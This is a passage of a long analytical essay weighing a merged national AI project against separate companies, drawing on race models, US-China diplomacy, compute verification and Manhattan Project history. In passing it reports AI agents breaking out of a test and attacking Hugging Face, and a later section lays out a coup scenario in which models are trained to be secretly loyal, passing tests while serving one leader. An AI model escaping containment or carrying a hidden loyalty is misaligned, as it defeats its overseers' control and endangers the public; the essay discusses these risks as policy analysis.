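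Disputes inside companies are harder for outsiders to judge. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

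Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. The researchers also wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If so, OpenAI may hear fewer warnings in future, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

A national project could make this problem worse. An employee who revealed classified information might be imprisoned as well as fired, and could not simply take the concern to a rival laboratory. American law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Without such a change, her dissent panel might get few cases.

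### What one command would change

The best argument for one command is that several developers have several chances to cause a disaster. The arithmetic that favoured parallel attempts at building a bomb counts against parallel AI projects. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. If their mistakes are related, the combined chance is lower, but it can't fall below 1 per cent. A merged project could lose this advantage, however, if its pooled compute let it build more dangerous models sooner.

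When developers act separately, the most optimistic one also tends to decide whether a risk is taken. Suppose five laboratories are considering the same risky training run, and each will go ahead if it puts the chance of disaster below 1 per cent. Their estimates are 0.2, 0.6, 1.5, 3 and 6 per cent. Two laboratories start training, although the middle estimate is above the limit. Ord calls this the unilateralist's curse, and cites advice from Nick Bostrom and colleagues that the group should vote or act on the middle estimate. A single command would help only if it pooled opinions in this way, because a commander with sole authority might be the optimist. Binding common limits could achieve much the same result without merging the laboratories.

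A single command would not make anyone more careful in the laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that state control of nuclear technology did not prevent accidents. Its example is the "demon core", a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos that killed two physicists. Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto it in August 1945. Nine months later, Louis Slotin's screwdriver slipped while he was using it to hold a metal shell partly open around the same core. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death. The article concludes that regulation would not do much for AI safety either, but this goes too far, since rules can prevent many accidents without preventing all of them.

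A single command would not remove the weaknesses that Ord found in the 1942 assessment of ignition risk either. Its scientists would still want their project to succeed, and secrecy would keep most critics out. Ord suggests having a "red team" make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of scientists analyse the danger from scratch. In an AI project, both groups would need access to the models and protection from the managers they criticised. They couldn't settle whether humans would lose control of AI as Bethe settled ignition, because they would have no established theory to calculate from. But they could show that a safety case was weak, and the board could then stop the work while researchers looked for a better one.

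Physicists who later worked on the atomic bomb once tried to make a decision collectively, but only those who took part followed it. In March 1939, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish their evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the other two's vote against it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which wasn't part of the vote, published its own results that spring, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

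## Would one project slow or speed the race between states?

The German project of 1939 was also one of the reasons for the American one. That August, Szilard and his friends persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, and many of the scientists who later built the bomb joined because they feared Hitler would get it first. Fear of China would drive a national AI project in much the same way. Such a project would stop American companies from racing one another, but China's reaction could either slow or speed the remaining race.

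### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

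A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

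s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both would prefer that they each raise safety to 0.9, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent and keep their chances of winning even. But either team could then gain by secretly cutting its precautions, so someone would have to enforce the arrangement.

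If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The second team could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would mean certain disaster, so it has no reason to try. With a lead of 0.6, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6.

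The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell when it is close. When capabilities are public and two teams are level, the leader takes almost no precautions. But knowing rivals' capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is when enmity is 0.5. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

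### Merging the American teams

Suppose the two teams in the example are American companies with no other competitors. If they merge, the combined project has no rival and so no reason to skimp on safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. If a Chinese team is also racing, the merger reduces the number of teams from three to two, and the chance of disaster falls only from 67 to 50 per cent.

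Even this assumes that a merger leaves enmity unchanged. The formula for uninformed teams multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose the two American teams merge under government control, and Beijing concludes that it now faces a weapons programme. The risk stays at 33 per cent if enmity rises to 0.75, and increases to 50 per cent if enmity rises to 1.

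The model leaves out an important advantage of merging because it draws every team's capability from the same range. A merged project would pool compute and researchers, and would probably have a longer lead. The model also assumes that each team sets its level of safety once and cannot change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that they are more likely to hold back together when the danger is greater, when safety research advances faster and when they care more about the future. But in this second model, the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself.

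In an illustrative calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that three racing companies have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 53 per cent with two companies, and to 6 per cent if all three stay separate but obey a common rule on how much compute goes into making models more capable. If only one company slows to that pace, the chance is 57 per cent. Binding rules could therefore provide most of the domestic benefit of a merger. But Gan leaves foreign rivals out of these calculations, and they are the usual reason for wanting a national project.

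### The race with Germany

The teams in these models know they have rivals, whereas the founders of the Manhattan Project only suspected they had one and were wrong about its strength for most of the war.

According to Ord, German scientists had understood by July 1940 how plutonium could be used in a bomb, and in April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they had wrongly measured how well graphite works in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort because it expected a bomb to take too long to affect the war and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Groves took over the American project three months later. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

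After the war Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race them, given what people knew at the time. A German chemist had discovered fission, the German government had committed itself early, and the country could afford a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The greatest danger was that Hitler alone would have the weapon. But even then, signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

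This is a good defence of starting the project, but a weaker one of how little the Allies did to check whether the race was real. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States hardly spied on the German programme until late in the war, given the trouble they took to sabotage its heavy water supply. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned that there was no German bomb project to deter, and he left. No other scientist resigned for that reason. By then the project no longer depended on the German threat to keep going, and about half of its total spending fell in 1944.

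American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 analysts with better information counted four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. Before paying for a crash programme in AI, a government should therefore find out whether its rival has one. It could look for leading researchers who stop publishing, or for chips that disappear from the market. The Soviets guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb partly because well-known physicists had stopped publishing.

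### What Soviet spies took

The race with the Soviet Union was real, and spying on the Manhattan Project helped the Soviets a lot. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. That year, Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the implosion design. By one Soviet estimate, the spies eventually supplied 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one to two years.

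The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the gap soon closed. The Soviets were one to three years behind with the hydrogen bomb, depending on which test one counts. They were ahead with intercontinental missiles, first testing one successfully in August 1957, 15 months before the United States did.

Key ideas leaked from the British and American atomic bomb programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even with security like that at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that AI developers cannot leave safety research until they are close to their goal, because the lead they planned to use for it may already be gone. China is probably only six to nine months behind, so one serious leak might erase the lead.

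A merger can give a single spy access to more secrets. Fuchs began by working for the British programme, passed secrets to Moscow from there, and moved to Los Alamos with a British team in August 1944. Combining the two Allied efforts therefore put him where there was most to steal. Similarly, a spy inside one AI company today learns mainly that company's methods, but if the government merged the companies, the same person might learn everybody's. Stricter vetting and protection of model weights could reduce this risk, but they would have to be much better than the companies' current security just to offset the greater loss from each leak.

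### A longer lead or a better target

The best argument for a merged project is that it could move faster and reveal less to its rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning from the leader's work and has less to copy as the gap closes. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and the model reproduces them only if the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying. Nobody has measured the true share, but if it is anywhere near that high, a project that kept its methods secret could gain months for safety work.

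The most direct objection is that China might sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs, then strike data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat could discourage any state from trying to dominate the others. They fear that without such restraint, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind.

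*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several reasons to doubt that sabotage would happen or work. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war, which is a big risk to take over an activity that looks harmless. Politicians may also regard superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

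A merged project would probably make sabotage more tempting. An attacker today would have to hit several companies to halt American progress, and those companies mostly look like businesses selling software. A single government project with the best researchers and the largest cluster would be a better target and would look more like a weapons programme, although the government could guard it more heavily and keep spare capacity elsewhere. Because of the project's secrecy, China could not tell whether it had stopped short of superintelligence, and might assume the worst and act on that.

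### Is China racing?

Sabotage belongs to the second of the three risks that Rendall and colleagues see in a race between the United States and China:

- **Losing.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.
- **War.** Each side would hand more military decisions to AI, leaving less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they could win. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is the likeliest place for a conflict.
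- **Loss of control.** A race leaves less time for alignment and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. If superintelligence escapes human control, it won't matter who built it.

They also answer Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to spend part of its lead on safety. His plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also optimistically assumes that a leader always turns its spare lead into precautions, but a president with a nine-month lead might prefer to extend it to twelve months.

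Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", including technology companies that would benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, citing its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

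The argument about chips is weaker than it was, because Washington tightened its restrictions again in November 2026. But Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government determined to reach AGI within a year or two would probably want every good chip it could get, though it might hesitate to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

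Public behaviour is poor evidence about secret programmes, and Rendall and his co-authors limit their claim to what China does in public. Still, a shortage of advanced chips would be hard to fake, and China's best-known developers complain of one. On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI but has no visible crash programme to build superintelligence. An American crash programme might prompt China to start one, especially if the US government described its own as a race to AGI, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did in its proposal.

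### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. Their leaders took up the subject again in the autumn of 2026, and what the two governments wrote then is more modest than what officials have said.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the fact sheet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both points in a one-page statement with few details. As these outlets describe them, neither document limits what anyone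 may build.

In his spoken remarks, however, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and he wanted to keep it that way. He also said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, but inspections would require doing so.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Press reports of this agreement rest on his interview and quote no written text. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This aim is broader and doesn't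 mention military operations.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries.

The incident channel may be more useful than the statement about military AI. If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a quick call could help convince Beijing that the US government had not ordered the attack. That would reduce the risk of war but would not slow the race.

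### Checking a limit on compute

An inspector would find it very hard to prove that a human really made a military decision. Training large models leaves more evidence, because it takes many chips, a lot of electricity and time. The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about three days. The 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring would need about five years. Inspectors therefore have to know where nearly all the advanced chips are and what the large clusters are running.

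The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause between the United States and China, and Gan describes how it would work. Each country would declare its compute and make its research transparent to the other. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and training runs would be allowed only in audited clusters. To find hidden data centres, they could compare the declarations with chip makers' sales records and look for buildings that use suspicious amounts of electricity.

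*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends easier steps that governments could take now, such as tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor them, and telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. These steps would prepare for inspections and help each government judge whether it was in a race, which the Allies failed to do with Germany. In *Racing to the Precipice*, greater knowledge of rivals usually raises the danger, but its teams all know that they are racing. A government that discovers its rival isn't racing has a reason to slow down.

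Verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Companies would go on installing chips, so a country that cheated later could catch up faster. In Gan's example, a secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one started two years later would need only 5.7. The other country has to discover the programme and respond within that time. Once it drops below 6.9 months, deterring cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. This happens nearly 19 months into the proposed five-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed values, but they show how much the quality of inspection matters.

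If the American projects merged, inspectors would have fewer organisations to deal with, and one official could promise that every American team had stopped. But the government would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into a project it had created to guard secrets. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm from what inspectors might learn, which could be greater for a military programme.

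Rival states can cooperate in some ways without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments should similarly share solutions to alignment, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. A national project could also publish such work, though its security officers might object that some of it would help China build more capable models.

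## Would one project put too much power in few hands?

A merged American project might gain a longer lead over China, but whoever ran it would gain the same lead over everyone else in the United States. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats this as the main argument against the US government merging all the American AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect "very unclear", but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good.

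### Racing, security and power

Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. A merger could widen or narrow the American lead over China. Pooled compute would speed up the American work, but bureaucracy and a smaller range of ideas would slow it down, and China might merge its own developers in response.

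Davidson and Hadshar's view of security is similarly mixed. They think a merger would do more to keep models from terrorists than from China. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but China would probably try harder and sooner to steal from it. Spies might also have more people to recruit, for example if three laboratories with 100 staff each became a crash programme with 1,000.

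A single project would probably concentrate power more than several would. It would have more resources than any company has now, and there would be no equally capable outsider to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason than competing companies to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the president, who can give one project more attention than each of several.

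Congress could require the project to share its models and limit how it spent its money. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules are a weaker check than competition, because customers will leave a company that stops selling good models, but the project could ignore its rules unless somebody enforced them. They have seen no convincing plan for enforcing the rules once the project is very powerful, and this is enough to make them lean against a merger.

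### What the critics replied

Readers challenged these conclusions in the comments on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One doubted that several companies could be as secure as one project, because some would care less about security and thieves would target those. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single project. With three companies the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance might fall to 33 per cent for each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

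1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

For the companies together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep a thief's chance of success down to about 21 per cent. These numbers are invented. The commenter also argued more generally that companies can restrain one another only if their models are about equally good, and in that case a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that several projects don't have to be as secure as one, only secure enough. They expect the government could protect two to five projects well enough to resist most attacks by leading states. The government may have the technical ability to do this, but it would also have to check that each company complied, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that security standards might be hard to audit.

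The same commenter argued that more projects bring more chances of disaster, and that one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent. One author answered that a single responsible laboratory might save the rest by solving alignment and sharing the solution. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two in five chance of solving it. But he accepted that his preference could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. If he is right, the best number of projects falls as AI becomes more capable.

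Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger from AI itself. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. A reader who thinks it much higher may care less about which humans are in charge, and may prefer one project because it is easier to stop. The authors agree that one project is easier to stop, but think even a pessimist should worry that a merger would intensify the race with China.

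One of them later became more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

### Fewer people who could refuse

People inside the AI industry can now object by leaving or by refusing a contract. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). When Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use, Emil Michael complained that the Pentagon was "dependent on this one provider" (Reason, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026).

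The Pentagon had other suppliers, so the refusal may not have changed what the armed forces could do. But it made the dispute public and brought it to court. If a national project had absorbed Anthropic, its managers would have worked for the government that wanted the restrictions removed. A researcher who resigned in protest would have had no other American frontier developer to join.

Resignations also matter less once AI systems do the work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A president or general with enough obedient autonomous weapons would not need those soldiers. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since some have succeeded with a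 few battalions when other forces stayed out.

The head of an AI project could take a less visible route. He would first replace most of his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves his interests when it can. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the systems the armed forces use.

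Merging AI developers into one project would make disloyal models easier to hide. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project, and the project's own audits might rely on disloyal models. If several developers were about equally capable, one company's models could check another's, and the armed forces could buy from more than one supplier.

In 2025 Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model. The scenario also assumes that AI reliably obeys its leader. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not following anyone's orders, and a plotter who relied on similar systems might lose control of the coup. Better alignment would remove that obstacle, so progress on misalignment, one of the main dangers of AI, could increase the danger of a coup.

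### What Congress and Truman knew

The leaders of the Manhattan Project did not seize power, but they showed that such a programme could be hidden from most of a democracy's legislators. They first paid for it with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. When they needed more in 1944, Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for, the reporter Catie Edmondson says in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Officials telephoned one senator an hour before his briefing and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

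Other members of Congress noticed the huge building sites. Truman, then a senator, led a committee on waste in war spending that wanted to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described Congress's growing impatience in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several other questions. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Patterson had told Engel that he himself did not know the nature of the project.

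Truman learned the details only after he became president. Twelve days after he took office, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked to speak with him about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). The next day, Stimson told him that the bomb would probably be ready within four months (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). The first one fell on Hiroshima less than 15 weeks later. Truman did not sign the War Department's order to use the bombs, which allowed the air force to drop more as they became ready. Only after the second bomb did he stop this and require his own approval for any further use.

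The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), describes an internal history from 1944 whose writers wrongly believed they had stopped foreign spies from learning anything substantial. He also notes that the project became a model for later secret programmes, with hidden budgets and as little notice to Congress as possible.

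### The Army gives up control

After the war, the War Department drafted a bill that might have left atomic energy under military control. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed the bill and lobbied against it. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress conceded in the Act that "unknown factors are involved" and gave the programme to five civilian commissioners, who took over from the Army in January 1947.

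The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, to "make continuing studies" of the commission's work. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed. This oversight was much stronger than Patterson had allowed, although the committee became an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power before Congress abolished it in 1977.

The new system was less open than the scientists had hoped. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how late changes to the act added heavy punishments for revealing nuclear secrets. It also notes that people often cite the act as the legal basis for the president's control of nuclear weapons. Congress had taken the programme away from the generals, but it had also strengthened the president's authority over the weapons.

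Starting in secret and adding oversight later worked tolerably well for the Manhattan Project, but the circumstances helped. The war had ended, Groves needed Congress for money, and scientists who understood the bomb were free to leave and argue in public. Groves also couldn't use the bomb to keep his job, whereas the head of an AI project could ask its models for help with dividing Congress, drafting legal arguments or discrediting critics. The transfer to civilian control took about 16 months after Japan's surrender, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models.

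The government would find it harder to hide the project itself. The $800 million was about 1 per cent of a year's war spending, while Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost roughly as much as the whole annual defence budget. But Congress could know that the cluster existed without knowing what its models could do. Edmondson expects officials would still share a secret this big with only a few senior members, who tend to be discreet.

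### Company heads decide alone too

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the opposite complaint, that companies have developed AI without oversight from a government that represents the people. A few senior officials oversaw the development of the bomb, and most elected representatives had no part in that oversight. Still, those officials answered to an elected president.

Gibbons compares chief executives with a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some members of Congress want a second person to approve any first use. But Congress can impeach a president, the 25th Amendment allows the removal of one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Chief executives answer mainly to investors, and Gibbons sees few consequences for those who abandon their public promises. She wants regulation that covers every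 developer.

Chief executives have no democratic mandate. A national project would put AI under someone whom voters can replace, but other restraints on that person might not hold. Impeachment is slow, and obedient AI would weaken officers' ability to refuse orders. The government can also restrain a company from outside, as it did in June 2026, when a single letter from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. Nobody outside the government could do that to a national project, although Congress could cut off its funding.

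Separate companies may not stay equal. Rising costs may force some out, and the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. Its unelected chief executive would then have much of the power that critics fear in a national project. Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership would spread the profits, but founders could still keep most of the votes.

### Safeguards for each arrangement

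Forethought recommends dividing control whether there is one project or several. The table applies Forethought's main ideas to three arrangements, though the entries for a joint project are largely inferred.

| Safeguard | Separate companies | One national project | One joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided keys | Several people in each company must approve dangerous uses; rivals' models check the results | Officials from different bodies must agree | Several governments must agree |
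| Courts | Can hear cases from staff, customers and officials | Can block unlawful orders, but often defer on secret defence matters | Need powers under the founding treaty |
| Legislatures | Set rules for all companies and question their heads | Control the budget, but depend on the project for facts | Can each withhold their own country's money |
| Shared access | Competition encourages it; law can require more | Law must require it | Members bargain for it |

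The atomic bomb was an early case of shared control. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the 1946 act, which ended most sharing of atomic secrets with Britain, and a legislature can easily destroy a safeguard by accident if it doesn't know the safeguard exists.

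Control would have to be divided over how an AI system is made as well as how it is used. Forethought wants different teams to control different stages of development. After training, they could take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies in several places, so that anyone who later altered the model would leave evidence. Forethought also suggests that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that people should be able to turn the weapons off with a switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. A safety board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would also help, but a secretly loyal model could pass its tests.

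Courts and legislatures need information before they can act. Forethought proposes giving legislators from all the major parties access to the same general-purpose models as the president and the project's leaders, so that no side has much better strategic advice than the others. The most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design, would stay restricted, and several bodies would monitor how people used them.

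If separate companies developed frontier AI, the law could stop the leader from getting too far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would spread power, but each additional copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

A compromise in the forum discussion would merge companies' pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and safety tests into one central project, which could do nothing else. More than five companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits to lobby politicians. But its leaders would still have the raw models first, and a loyalty hidden in those models could carry over into every company's version. The companies might also start racing again in reinforcement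 learning, which comes after pre-training.

Forethought thinks these safeguards must be in place before AI can help much with a coup. Patterson could satisfy Engel for a while with a list of roads and houses. A legislator with full access to an AI project could ask much better questions, but would need expert staff independent of the project to check whether the answers were true.

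## What a government would need to be able to do

A government that wanted to run, limit or simply understand frontier AI would need experts who don't work for the developers. It would also need money and compute, ways to test models and protect their weights, officials who can decide quickly, and programmes that continue after an election. It would need legal powers too, but without engineers it could do little more with them than order a company to stop.

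| Capacity | What the old projects had | What governments have in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and compute | About 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | AI research budgets of a few billion dollars at most; supercomputers for science | Companies own nearly all frontier compute |
| Technical staff | Thousands of scientists on the bomb | Small specialist institutes | The people who can build frontier models work for companies |
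| Model evaluation | Full-scale tests run by the government | Voluntary access in the US and Britain; legal powers in the EU and China | No agreed test for catastrophic risk |
| Protection of secrets | Closed sites and vetting, which Soviet spies got past | Secure networks for classified work | Developers' weights are outside those networks |
| Fast decisions | One commander under a committee of three | Emergency orders from a few officials | No settled procedure for an AI crisis |
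| Continuity | A war, then a law; a Moon deadline that outlasted two presidents | Mostly executive orders in the US; a statute in the EU; one-party rule in China | A new American president can cancel most of it |

### How big the old projects were

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what a national AI project could train if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They put the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion in today's economy, and Apollo's at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion.

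Ord seems to disagree about the bomb. In one passage he says the programme used about a two-thousandth of GDP at its peak, which is 0.05 per cent, but in another he gives 0.4 per cent. Annual spending settles the matter. The programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, with 51 per cent of that in 1944, when American GDP was about $224 billion:

0.51 × 1.83 / 224 ≈ 0.4 per cent

One two-thousandth of GDP that year was only $112 million, about an eighth of what the programme spent, so the smaller figure is a mistake.

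The Apollo figure is too high for a different reason, because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts Apollo alone at $3.0 billion in its peak year, 1966, which was also about 0.4 per cent of GDP. At the same share of today's GDP, each project would cost about $122 billion in its peak year.

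A government could not count on its first budget being enough. According to Stine, the original estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946.

### What the money would buy

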